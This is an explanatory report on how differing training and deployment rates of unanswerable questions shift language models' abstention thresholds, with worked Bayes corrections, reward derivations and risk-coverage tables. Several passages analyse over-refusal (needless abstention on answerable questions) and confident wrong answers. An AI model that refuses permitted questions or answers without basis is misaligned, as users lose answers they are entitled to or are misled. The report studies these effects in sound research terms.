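# Mismatch between training and deployment base rates of unanswerable queries

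## Unanswerable questions and how often they occur

In research on language models, an unanswerable question is one that a system cannot answer correctly from what it knows or from the text it is given, so it should decline, for example by saying "I don't know". Developers teach models to decline by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller, targeted set of examples) on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The base rate, written π, is the share of questions in a set that are unanswerable. Whoever builds the training data either chooses π or accepts the rate that their collection method produces. The model's eventual users may ask unanswerable questions at a different rate.

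The two rates can differ even inside a single dataset. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a system must either find the answer to a question in a given paragraph or abstain. Every question in the earlier version, SQuAD 1.1, had an answer in its paragraph. For SQuAD 2.0, paid crowdworkers added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Each new question had to refer to things in its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It does not answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but a careless reader could give the name of the 1940 act.

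| Split | Questions | Unanswerable | Base rate | Base rate with removed articles put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33% | 33% (none removed) |
| Development | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50% | about 36% |
| Test | 8,862 | 4,332 | 49% | about 31% |

The share of unanswerable questions rises from a third in the training set to a half in the development and test sets because Rajpurkar and colleagues removed articles with no unanswerable questions from only the latter two. This cut the development set from 48 articles to 35 and the test set from 46 to 28. The training set kept all 442 articles, including 157 with no unanswerable questions. The last column of the table estimates the base rates without this removal by counting all the answerable questions that SQuAD 1.1 had in the development and test sets (10,570 and 9,533). By this estimate, all three splits would have had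 roughly the same base rate.

The systems tested by Rajpurkar and colleagues estimate the probability that a question is unanswerable and abstain when it exceeds a threshold. Tuning that threshold on the development set worked slightly better than taking the model's most probable output, which they say is "possibly due to the different proportions of negative examples at training and test time". This guess is reasonable, since a model trained on data where one question in three lacks an answer will tend to output probabilities that reflect that proportion.

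The base rate of unanswerable questions also affects scores. A system that abstains on every question gets 48.9 F1 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, and abstaining earns full marks on an unanswerable question and nothing on an answerable one, so this score equals the percentage of test questions that are unanswerable. With the training set's proportions, the same system would get about 33. The best of the three systems that the researchers tested got 66.3. Human annotators got 89.5, helped by instructions that told them to expect both kinds of question in every paragraph. The measured base rate also depends on how accurate the labels are. The researchers manually checked 100 development questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 had answers.

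Evenly split test sets are still common, now by design. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) drew balanced samples from SQuAD 2.0 and five other datasets. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, balanced its refusal tests by randomly discarding questions until the answerable and unanswerable ones were equal in number. An even split is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often users ask unanswerable questions. The rate can be very different when nobody writes questions to be unanswerable. For NewsQA, a dataset that Rajpurkar and colleagues discuss, crowdworkers wrote questions after reading only a summary of a news article, and 9.5% of these questions proved unanswerable from the full text. The final dataset excludes them.

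### Three meanings of "unanswerable"

Researchers sort unanswerable questions in several ways, mostly by what is wrong with the question. For base rates, it is more useful to sort them by what would have to change for the question to become answerable.

Some questions have no answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, give the example of cot(−540°), which is undefined. Others are open questions that nobody can settle, which the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) calls "model-agnostic unknown" knowledge. Questions that leave out essential information are also unanswerable as asked. In *AbstentionBench*, a large test of when models abstain, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg/kg but does not mention the dog's weight. Even a better model could not work out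 the weight. The base rate of such questions depends on the people asking, so it does not change when the developer replaces the model.

Or the answer exists, but the text that the system has to work from lacks it. This is SQuAD 2.0's meaning, and it matters most for retrieval-augmented generation, where a system first searches a document collection and then answers from what it finds. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. A question's status therefore depends on the search step as well as on the question. At the Danish National Encyclopedia, Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, ran the same 1,000 user queries through several search methods and found no source at all for 37.4% of them with the simplest method, against 13.6% with the most elaborate.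 The users and their questions were identical. (Finding a source does not mean that the answer is in it, so the share of truly unanswerable queries may be higher in both cases.)

A dataset's own labels can mislead about which questions are answerable. Joren and colleagues had a language model judge whether the text accompanying each question in the "answerable" subset of the dataset Musique was sufficient to answer it. The model judged the text insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. It was right on 93% of a separate set of 115 hand-labelled cases, so its errors explain some of that share, but hardly most of it. Cutting the text to its first 2,000 tokens (word fragments) raised the share further.

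In the remaining case, the answer is well known, but not to this model. The base rate then depends on both the model and the question set, so researchers have to measure it again for every model. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten responses to each question and counted the question as known only if all ten were correct. By this measure, Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, did not know 54.95% of the test questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA and 75.35% of those from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches. Larger models had fewer unknown questions. So did the same model under a laxer rule, such as one requiring five correct responses out of ten, so the figure depends partly on the threshold the researchers choose. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* counts a question as unknown only if the model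 fails under every possible phrasing. Some of the questions that Cheng and colleagues' procedure counts as unknown would not meet that definition, because the model could answer them if they were worded differently.

The share of questions a model cannot answer can vary widely between models. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 6,000 difficult factual questions without access to search. The most accurate, Grok 4 and GPT-5, answered 39% correctly and Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16%, so the share without a correct answer ran from 61% to 84%. These shares are upper limits on what the models did not know, because they were told to answer only when confident. By late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed a best accuracy of 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1, which would lower the share to 32% if the questions have stayed the same. A training set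 that labels questions "unknown" based on what one model knows is therefore out of date for its successor.

Whether a question is answerable can change with time alone. For questions about changing facts, Kirichenko and colleagues count a question as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the models' training data ended. The same question would be answerable for a model whose training data includes the change.

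A question can also be unanswerable under one meaning and answerable under another, depending on what the system may use. Joren and colleagues found that leading models gave the correct answer in 35–62% of cases where the text was insufficient, partly because they already knew it. Such a question is unanswerable for a system that has to stick to the documents, as a legal research tool might, but answerable for one that may also draw on memory. For the second kind of system, a base rate of unanswerable questions measured from the documents alone will be too high.

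### Measuring abstention

An abstention is a response that declines to give an answer, but some definitions are broader. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, allows for partial abstention, such as a disclaimer followed by a guess. AbstentionBench counts a response as an abstention if it communicates uncertainty or caveats. Under the narrower definition, a guess with a disclaimer is still an answer, so two studies can report different abstention rates for the same set of responses.

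Each question is either answerable or unanswerable, and the system either answers or abstains, so there are four possible outcomes. This table gives counts for a hypothetical system that abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. The system receives 1,000 questions, first with a base rate of 50% unanswerable questions and then with a base rate of 10%.

| | System answers | System abstains |
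|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | Answer, usually right: 450, then 810 | Needless abstention: 50, then 90 |
| **Unanswerable question** | Answer without basis: 100, then 20 | Correct abstention: 400, then 80 |

The *correct abstention rate* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains, here 80%. The *needless abstention rate* is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains, here 10%. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither changes with the base rate as long as each row contains the same kinds of questions.

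Measures that combine answerable and unanswerable questions change with the base rate. Abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were correct, is 400 out of 450 (89%) in the first case and 80 out of 170 (47%) in the second, though the system abstains on each kind of question at the same rate in both cases. A precision figure from a balanced test set, such as the ones in *Stick to What You Know*, holds for a base rate of 50% and may be quite different at other base rates.

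The names of these metrics can also cause confusion. Wen and colleagues' over-conservativeness score is the needless abstention rate. Their abstention recall is lower than the correct abstention rate whenever the system makes ordinary mistakes, because its denominator also includes answerable questions that the system got wrong. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If every such question is treated as unanswerable for that model, this rate comes close to one minus the correct abstention rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku knew much less than GPT-5 and was much readier to abstain, with a hallucination rate of 26% compared with 81% for GPT-5.

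A cautious system will abstain needlessly on some questions, and this can be acceptable. *Over-refusal* means abstaining on answerable questions more often than the consequences of errors justify, and *under-refusal* means answering unanswerable questions more often than those consequences justify. A needless abstention rate of 10% may be over-refusal in a pub-quiz app but sensible in a tool that gives drug doses. Whether a rate is acceptable also depends on the base rate of unanswerable questions. In the first case above, the system makes eight correct abstentions for each needless one, while in the second it makes fewer than one. A developer who accepts the first ratio could well reject the second.

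### Refusals of harmful requests

Models also decline requests that they could fulfil, because the result would be dangerous or against the developer's policy. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in training data, makes this distinction in its title. The two kinds of refusal can use similar words, and Wen and colleagues treat both as abstention, but there is some evidence that models handle them separately. Du and Hu looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that separates impossible maths and code problems from solvable ones, and compared it with the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Across 11 models, the average cosine between the two was 0.087, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Their main result covers only formally impossible problems, so it may not apply to questions about a passage that lacks the answer.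 Still, it is a reason to treat experiments on safety refusals only as analogous evidence, even when they varied the share of refusals in training as one would want to for unanswerable questions.

### Training share and deployment rate

The base rate of unanswerable queries in the fine-tuning data is the *training share*, and the base rate in real traffic is the *deployment rate*. A developer who fine-tunes on SQuAD 2.0 has a training share of one third, which is unrelated to what their users ask. The deployment rate might be a twentieth or two thirds. Few developers will know it when they assemble the data, and for two of the three meanings of "unanswerable" it shifts whenever they update the model or the documents. This report covers how over-cautious or under-cautious a model becomes when the two rates differ, and what a developer can do about it.

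## How the training share enters the decision to abstain

If a developer knows both the training share and the deployment rate, a short calculation shows how far to correct the model's caution. It starts from Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the evidence in a particular case. The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of one third is odds of 1 to 2, or 0.5, and in general a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). For any question:

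odds that it is unanswerable = likelihood ratio × π/(1 − π)

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the question and any accompanying text. It is the frequency of such input among unanswerable questions divided by its frequency among answerable ones. The other factor, the prior odds, depends only on the base rate.

Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 questions by hand and found that 9 were unanswerable because a crowdworker had added or removed a negation. Suppose that 3% of answerable questions look the same (an invented figure). A question of this type then has a likelihood ratio of 3, whatever the base rate. If one question in three is unanswerable, the prior odds are 0.5, so the odds for this question are 1.5 and its probability of being unanswerable is 60%. That probability is 14% if only 5% of questions are unanswerable (prior odds of 1/19) and 75% if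 half are.

Training pushes a classifier's output towards the share of unanswerable questions among similar training examples, 60% in this case. That share already includes the training odds, so the classifier does not learn the two factors separately. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) point out in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that such probabilities are not valid for real-world data in which the classes have different frequencies.

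Taking the training odds out again is easy. Write s for the training share and d for the deployment rate. Dividing the trained odds by the old prior odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the new prior odds gives the odds that apply to real users:

deployment odds = trained odds × [d/(1 − d)] ÷ [s/(1 − s)]

Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent formula for probabilities in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If the future base rate is unknown during training, Elkan considers it reasonable to train on an even split and apply the formula later. The proof assumes that only the proportions change, while the questions within each class stay the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call this label shift in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. If users' unanswerable questions differ in kind from those in the training data, the likelihood ratios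 change too and the formula no longer holds.

### Costs and the abstention threshold

Whether to abstain also depends on how bad each mistake is. When the system abstains on an answerable question, the user loses the value of a correct answer, N. When it answers an unanswerable question, the user suffers some harm, W. Elkan warns that people easily measure different losses from different baselines, so N and W are both relative to getting no answer.

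Assume for now that the system's answers to answerable questions are always right. If a question has probability p of being unanswerable, answering it does an expected harm of pW and brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)N. Abstaining is better when the harm is larger, which happens when the odds p/(1 − p) exceed N/W. Since the system outputs trained odds, the threshold needs converting:

abstain when trained odds > (N/W) × [s/(1 − s)] × [(1 − d)/d]

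With equal costs, a training share of one third, as in SQuAD 2.0, and a deployment rate of 5%, the odds threshold is 1 × 0.5 × 19 = 9.5. The system should therefore abstain only when its trained probability that a query is unanswerable exceeds 9.5/10.5, or 0.905. At a deployment rate of 50%, the odds threshold is 0.5, which is a probability of 0.33.

| Deployment rate | Likelihood ratio that justifies abstaining | Threshold on the trained probability |
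|---|---|---|
| 5% | above 19 | 0.905 |
| 10% | above 9 | 0.82 |
| 33% | above 2 | 0.50 |
| 50% | above 1 | 0.33 |

A model that keeps a threshold of 0.5 abstains at any likelihood ratio above 2, regardless of what share of its users' queries is unanswerable. It therefore abstains too often when that share is 5% and too rarely when it is 50%.

The over-refusal is much more serious in this example. When 50% of deployment questions are unanswerable, the uncorrected model makes the wrong choice only for questions with a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2. The worst errors are near 2, where 67% of questions are unanswerable. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, answering these questions has an average loss 0.33 higher than abstaining. When 5% are unanswerable, the model makes the wrong choice for questions with a likelihood ratio between 2 and 19. Near 2, about 90% of questions have an answer,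 and abstaining has an average loss 0.81 higher than answering.

### Should costs alone decide?

One might object that caution should depend on the consequences of errors and not on how often unanswerable questions come up. A medical assistant ought to be careful even if nearly all of its users' questions have answers. The classic theory of abstention can seem to support this objection, because its threshold depends on costs and contains no base rate. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, a 1970 paper reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), C. K. Chow of IBM analysed pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input and leave it for, say, manual inspection. The best rule is to reject when the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − t, where t is the extra cost of a rejection over a correct decision, divided by the extra cost of an error over a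 correct decision. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same rule to language models, which should answer only if the probability of being correct exceeds one minus the cost of abstaining.

Chow compares the threshold with posterior probabilities, which already include the base rate because they combine the evidence with the frequency of each class. The objection therefore holds only if a system's probabilities are correct for its users. If they come from training data with another base rate, a threshold based only on how bad each error is gets applied to the wrong number. Written in terms of the evidence, the rule is to abstain when the likelihood ratio exceeds (N/W) × (1 − d)/d, and both factors matter equally. A medical assistant with a deployment rate of 5%, for which a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as a needless abstention, should abstain at any likelihood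 ratio above 1. So should a quiz app with a deployment rate of 50%, for which the two errors are equally bad.

Developers can also get the threshold they want by changing the training data, and Elkan derived how many examples this takes. To make a learner with a built-in threshold of 0.5 behave as if its threshold were 0.905, the developer multiplies the number of answerable examples by 9.5. If the training share starts at one third, this gives 19 answerable examples for every unanswerable one, a training share of 5%. So when the two kinds of error are equally bad, training at the deployment rate has the same effect as correcting the threshold afterwards.

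Every training share therefore also implies a judgment about how much worse a wrong answer is than a needless abstention, whether or not the developer intended one. A model with a training share of one third, a threshold of 0.5 and a deployment rate of 5% behaves as a correctly adjusted model would if wrong answers were 9.5 times as bad as needless abstentions. That ratio may well be right for some products, and the mismatch does no harm there. But the developer would have arrived at it by luck, and the implied ratio would change with the deployment rate.

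For the learning methods examined in the paper, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and accounting for costs only when making decisions. In medicine, developers often train on more balanced classes than clinicians encounter. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) similarly argues that scores should account for known label shifts and the relative costs of errors.

### U-Net's threshold

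SQuAD 2.0 offers a rough test of the formula, because its share of unanswerable questions rises from a third in training to about half in testing. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a system should abstain when its trained probability that a question is unanswerable exceeds 0.33. In *U-Net*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2018) built a reading-comprehension system with a separate output for judging whether a question has an answer. They considered the default threshold of 0.5 unsuitable for the test set because the proportions differed, and set it to 0.7.

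U-Net abstains when the probability that a question is unanswerable is above 0.3. Its threshold of 0.7 applies to the probability that the question is *answerable*, and the system abstains below it. Sun and colleagues describe the output as the probability that the question is *unanswerable*, which would mean that a threshold of 0.7 produces less abstention than 0.5. But they also write that a threshold of 0 makes the system treat every question as answerable, and that raising it leads to more abstention. Both statements make sense only if the output is the probability of answerability. The formula for the training loss confirms this, because the loss falls as the output rises on questions that have answers.

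That is close to 0.33, but Sun and colleagues judged thresholds by F1 rather than accuracy, so an answer often gets only partial credit, while a correct abstention gets full credit. When U-Net had to answer every answerable development question, it averaged 84.8 F1. For a question with probability p of being unanswerable at deployment, answering therefore scores about 0.848 × (1 − p) and abstaining scores p, so abstaining scores higher when the deployment odds are above 0.848 instead of 1. If the proportions had been the same in training and testing, this would have lowered the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.46. Multiplying by the training odds of 0.5 as well gives trained odds of 0.424 and a threshold of 0.30.

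The agreement is closer than we should expect, because U-Net's probabilities may not be well calibrated, 84.8 is an average over easy and hard questions, and 0.7 is presumably a round number read off a graph. The direction of the change is better evidence than its exact size. Sun and colleagues report that overall F1 improved only slightly, much as Rajpurkar and colleagues found when they tuned their own thresholds. We should expect a small gain, because a shift from a third to a half affects only questions that were already close calls.

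### Reinforcement learning with a reward for refusing

Developers also teach abstention through reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded responses more likely. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) did this with maths problems, some of which they had made unanswerable, for instance by removing necessary information. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" in response to an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. Shi and colleagues do not work out the threshold this reward implies, but it can be derived in a few steps.

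Suppose that a problem has probability p of being unanswerable and that the model solves a fraction q of the answerable problems like it. Answering earns (1 − p)q on average, and refusing earns p. Refusing therefore pays when p > (1 − p)q, or equivalently when:

p > q/(1 + q)

A model that solves every answerable problem of this type should refuse when p is above 0.5. One that solves only a quarter of them should refuse when p is above 0.2, because refusing forfeits fewer correct answers. A quarter is realistic for hard problems. Shi and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary reinforcement learning on data without unanswerable problems, and both scored 0.25 on a set of olympiad problems.

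The training share affects p. By Bayes' rule, refusing is better than answering when the likelihood ratio exceeds q(1 − s)/s. The table lists this threshold for the four non-zero training shares in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

| Training share | Likelihood ratio needed if the model solves 90% | Likelihood ratio needed if it solves 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 25 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 0.58 |
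| 50% | 0.9 | 0.25 |

When the threshold likelihood ratio is below 1, refusing can earn the model more reward even if the evidence suggests that the problem is answerable. With a training share of 50% and hard problems, which the model solves a quarter of the time, it should refuse unless the evidence for answerability is at least 4 to 1. If the model cannot distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems at all, every likelihood ratio is 1, and refusing everything earns the most reward once the training share exceeds q/(1 + q), where q is the model's success rate on answerable problems. For the hard problems, that cutoff is 20%.

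Under the same reward, the model should refuse in deployment when the likelihood ratio exceeds q(1 − d)/d. Dividing this threshold by the training threshold cancels q, so the correction is the same as for a classifier. If the share of unanswerable queries falls from 10% in training to 1% in deployment, for example, the likelihood ratio needed to refuse is 11 times higher for both easy and hard problems.

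This reward is not equivalent to Chow's rule, however. When a problem is answerable but too hard for the model, a wrong guess and a refusal both earn 0, so the model loses nothing by guessing. Chow's rule would reject any input with a 25% chance of a correct decision, unless the penalty for a rejection was at least three quarters of the penalty for an error. Under Shi and colleagues' reward, a model with that success rate should still guess as long as p is below 0.2. For the user, a question that is too hard for the model is just as unanswerable as one that has no answer, but the reward gives no credit for refusing it.

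### What happens when the assumptions fail

The derivation makes three assumptions, any of which can be false: the model is calibrated, training achieves its objective, and the model's text matches what a threshold rule would produce.

If the model is not calibrated, 0.905 cannot be treated as a reliable probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes several thresholds related to the classes. Elkan advises finding the threshold empirically for naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple statistical models that usually rank examples in the right order but tend to give probabilities that are too extreme.

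*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the estimated probability only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. But a different base rate moves the threshold, and a model whose probabilities are accurate around 0.5 may be badly off around a corrected threshold of 0.905.

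Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, applied the optimal rule for abstaining to poor probability estimates. They gave ten models from 2025 questions from HLE, a very difficult benchmark, and scored a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −λ. Under this scoring, the best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). For penalties of 10 or more, the researchers calculated what each model would have scored had it followed this policy using its stated confidence. All ten scores improved, with GPT-4.1-mini's rising from −0.85 to −0.17 on a normalised scale, but all remained below the zero that the models would have got by never answering. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence was 0.91, with a calibration error of 0.84 (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy), so many of its wrong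 answers passed even a strict threshold.

Training can also stop before the model fully fits its objective. The model then reflects only part of the training odds, so dividing by all of them would overcorrect. How much of the odds a model learns depends on the type of learner. Elkan found that changing the class balance usually has little effect on how decision trees grow, and none on their structure under one splitting criterion. The same change can drastically affect pruning, and can even reduce the tree to a single node that always predicts the common class. This theory doesn't establish which of these cases a fine-tuned language model resembles.

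Reinforcement learning has a further difficulty. It can reward only responses that the model produces, so a model that never writes "I don't know" can't earn the reward for it. This might explain why Shi and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused only 1% of the unanswerable test problems after training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable, while the other three refused 73–90%. But training may also have worked as intended. If the small model could not tell which problems were unanswerable, its likelihood ratios were all close to 1. At a training share of 10%, refusing would then earn more reward on average than answering only on problems that the model solved less than 11% of the time, so its best policy may have been to almost never refuse.

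A model that writes text does not explicitly compare a probability with a threshold, so whether it abstains depends on how the software picks the words. If the software samples from the model's probabilities, a model that gives "I don't know" a probability of 60% will abstain in about six out of ten attempts at the same question. A higher training share then makes abstention somewhat more frequent on every question, rather than moving a cutoff between questions the model answers and questions it declines. If the software always picks the most probable response, the model abstains when "I don't know" is more probable than any single answer. This can happen at a probability of only 30% if the other 70% is spread over ten names. The implied threshold can therefore be well below 0.5, and it varies with the number of plausible answers.

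Evidence also suggests that models don't adjust their threshold when the prompt gives them a reason to. Wang and colleagues stated the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and varied it from 0.1 to 100. At 100, answering is worthwhile only with confidence of about 99%, but the models abstained hardly more often than at low penalties. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) likewise reports serious weaknesses in how language models adapt to stated levels of risk. Both studies varied penalties, not base rates, but the two multiply in the rule, so telling a model in the prompt that its users rarely ask unanswerable questions may be equally ineffective. If so, a developer would have to make the correction outside the model, using an estimate of the probability that a question is unanswerable. The model's stated confidence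 is the easiest estimate to get, but Wang and colleagues caution that it may differ from whatever internal estimate drives the model's decision to answer.

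## Risk-coverage curves when the base rate changes

Researchers often present abstention results as a risk-coverage curve, which plots how often a system's answers are wrong against the share of queries it answers. The curve depends on the base rate of unanswerable queries in the test set, so a curve from a balanced benchmark can look quite different from one a developer would get from real users, even if the users ask the same kinds of questions.

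The terms come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to classify. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a classifier f, which picks an answer, paired with a selection function g, which determines whether the system gives it. For a system that either answers or abstains, g is 1 when it answers and 0 when it abstains.

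coverage = average of g

selective risk = average of (loss × g) ÷ coverage

Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. If every wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the share of its answers that are wrong. Both are averages over what El-Yaniv and Wiener call the underlying distribution of inputs, which includes the base rate. They studied problems in which some rule labels every input correctly. Unanswerable questions don't fit that assumption, but the definitions still work if any answer to such a question counts as an error.

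The selection function is usually a threshold on a confidence score. To draw the curve, a researcher has the system answer every test question, sorts the answers by score and sets the threshold so that only the most confident answer passes. Lowering the threshold adds one answer at a time, and each step gives a new coverage and risk. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, did this for an image classifier on 10,000 test images. The classifier was wrong on about 29% of all the images, and on about 6% of those left after it rejected the half with the lowest scores. A perfect score would rank every error below every correct answer, so the risk would stay at zero up to about 71% coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

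Answering fewer questions does not always reduce risk. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), whose paper is also called *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested six language models on biomedical questions from the PubMedQA dataset. Four of the six had a slightly higher risk at 80% coverage than at 90%, so the answers they withheld between those two levels were better than average.

### Coverage and risk as functions of the base rate

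Three rates describe a system at a given threshold: the correct abstention rate a, the needless abstention rate b, and the error rate e on the answerable questions that it answers. Among all questions, a share (1 − π)(1 − b) are answerable and get an answer, and a share π(1 − a) are unanswerable and get one anyway. Adding them gives the coverage, and counting the errors among them gives the risk:

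coverage = (1 − π)(1 − b) + π(1 − a)

risk = [(1 − π)(1 − b)e + π(1 − a)] ÷ coverage

The hypothetical system from earlier abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. Suppose it also gets 10% of its answers to answerable questions wrong. The table shows its average results on 1,000 questions.

| | π = 50% | π = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 405 | 769.5 |
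| Answerable, answered wrongly | 45 | 85.5 |
| Answerable, abstained | 50 | 95 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 100 | 10 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 400 | 40 |
| **Coverage** | 55% | 86.5% |
| **Selective risk** | 26.4% | 11.0% |
| **Share of abstentions that are needless** | 11% | 70% |

The system is the same at both base rates. At 50%, a developer would probably worry that more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. At 5%, the developer would be more likely to hear complaints about refusals, since seven in ten refusals are needless.

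The main source of error also changes. At 50%, 100 of the 145 wrong answers are to unanswerable questions, and abstaining on all of them would cut the risk from 26.4% to 10%. At 5%, only 10 of about 96 wrong answers are to unanswerable questions, and abstaining on all of them would cut the risk by just one percentage point, so the developer would do better to improve the answers to answerable questions.

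A threshold that meets a coverage target at one base rate can miss it at another. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to reach a target coverage c, which is to set the threshold at the percentile of held-out confidence scores that rejects a share 1 − c. If half the held-out questions are unanswerable, a developer who wants 55% coverage will arrive at the example system's threshold. If 5% of questions in deployment are unanswerable, the same threshold gives 86.5% coverage.

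Formal guarantees have the same weakness. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents an algorithm that lets the developer choose a maximum risk. It tries a series of thresholds, counts the errors among the accepted examples and calculates an upper bound on the true risk that holds with a chosen probability. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with a maximum risk of 1% and a probability of 99.9%, the classifier had a test error of 0.92% at 79% coverage. The proof assumes that the examples used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as future inputs. For the example system, a developer who used this method on data with a base rate of 5% might get a valid guarantee of at most 12% risk, then see 26% risk if half the real queries were unanswerable.

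### The shape of the curve

To see a whole curve, suppose the system scores how likely each question is to be unanswerable, and its developer can choose a lenient, middle or strict threshold. The middle threshold is the one used so far, and the abstention rates for the other two are invented. Suppose also that the score carries no information about which answerable questions the system will get wrong, so e stays at 10% at all three thresholds.

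| Threshold | Correct / needless abstention | Coverage and risk, π = 50% | Coverage and risk, π = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | 0% / 0% | 100%, 55.0% | 100%, 14.5% |
| Lenient | 50% / 2% | 74%, 40.4% | 95.6%, 12.4% |
| Middle | 80% / 10% | 55%, 26.4% | 86.5%, 11.0% |
| Strict | 95% / 30% | 37.5%, 16.0% | 66.8%, 10.3% |

The curve is steep at a base rate of 50% and almost flat at 5%. Moving from the lenient to the strict threshold lowers risk by 24 percentage points at 50%. At 5%, the same change lowers it by only two points and makes the system stop answering nearly 29% of all questions.

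At full coverage, the system answers every unanswerable question wrongly, so its risk is π + (1 − π)e and cannot be lower than π. A system with a perfect detector of unanswerable questions would answer all the answerable ones and stop at a coverage of 1 − π, where its risk would be e. Any further answers would be wrong. Risk at 80% coverage on a balanced benchmark therefore depends largely on the benchmark. A system that answers 80% of the questions must answer at least 30% of all the questions wrongly, a risk of at least 37.5%, however good the model is. At a base rate of 5%, the same coverage is possible with no errors.

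### Restating a result for another base rate

Benchmark builders set their own base rates. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, built OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, to test how a search tool affects language models. The two test sets in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a study of maths problems, also have equal halves: 284 questions of each kind in one and 300 of each in the other. Anyone can restate such results for a different base rate if the researchers report them separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, as both of these studies do. The overall share of right outcomes, counting a correct abstention as right, is:

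overall accuracy = (1 − π) × accuracy on answerable questions + π × correct abstention rate

A change in the base rate of unanswerable questions can reverse a conclusion about whether search helps a model. Without search, the small model Hermes3-3B answered 35.0% of the answerable questions in OverSearchQA correctly and abstained on 60.8% of the unanswerable ones. With search, these figures were 54.2% and 27.5%. At the benchmark's base rate of 50%, search lowers overall accuracy from 47.9% to 40.9%. At 5%, search raises it from 36.3% to 52.9%. Search improves this model's overall accuracy only when the base rate is below about 37%. Averaged over all nine models that Xie and colleagues tested with and without search, overall accuracy improves with search as long as fewer than about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable.

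Selective risk is harder to restate because it requires separate values for b and e. The 54.2% combines them, because the other 45.8% of answerable questions could have received wrong answers or needless abstentions. At a base rate of 5%, Hermes3-3B with search would have a risk of about 7% if that 45.8% were all abstentions and 48% if it were all wrong answers. Researchers who want others to reuse their results should therefore report a, b and e. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a and b as its two measures of abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report abstention recall, which is calculated on the questions that call for abstention, and put precision and F1 in an appendix.

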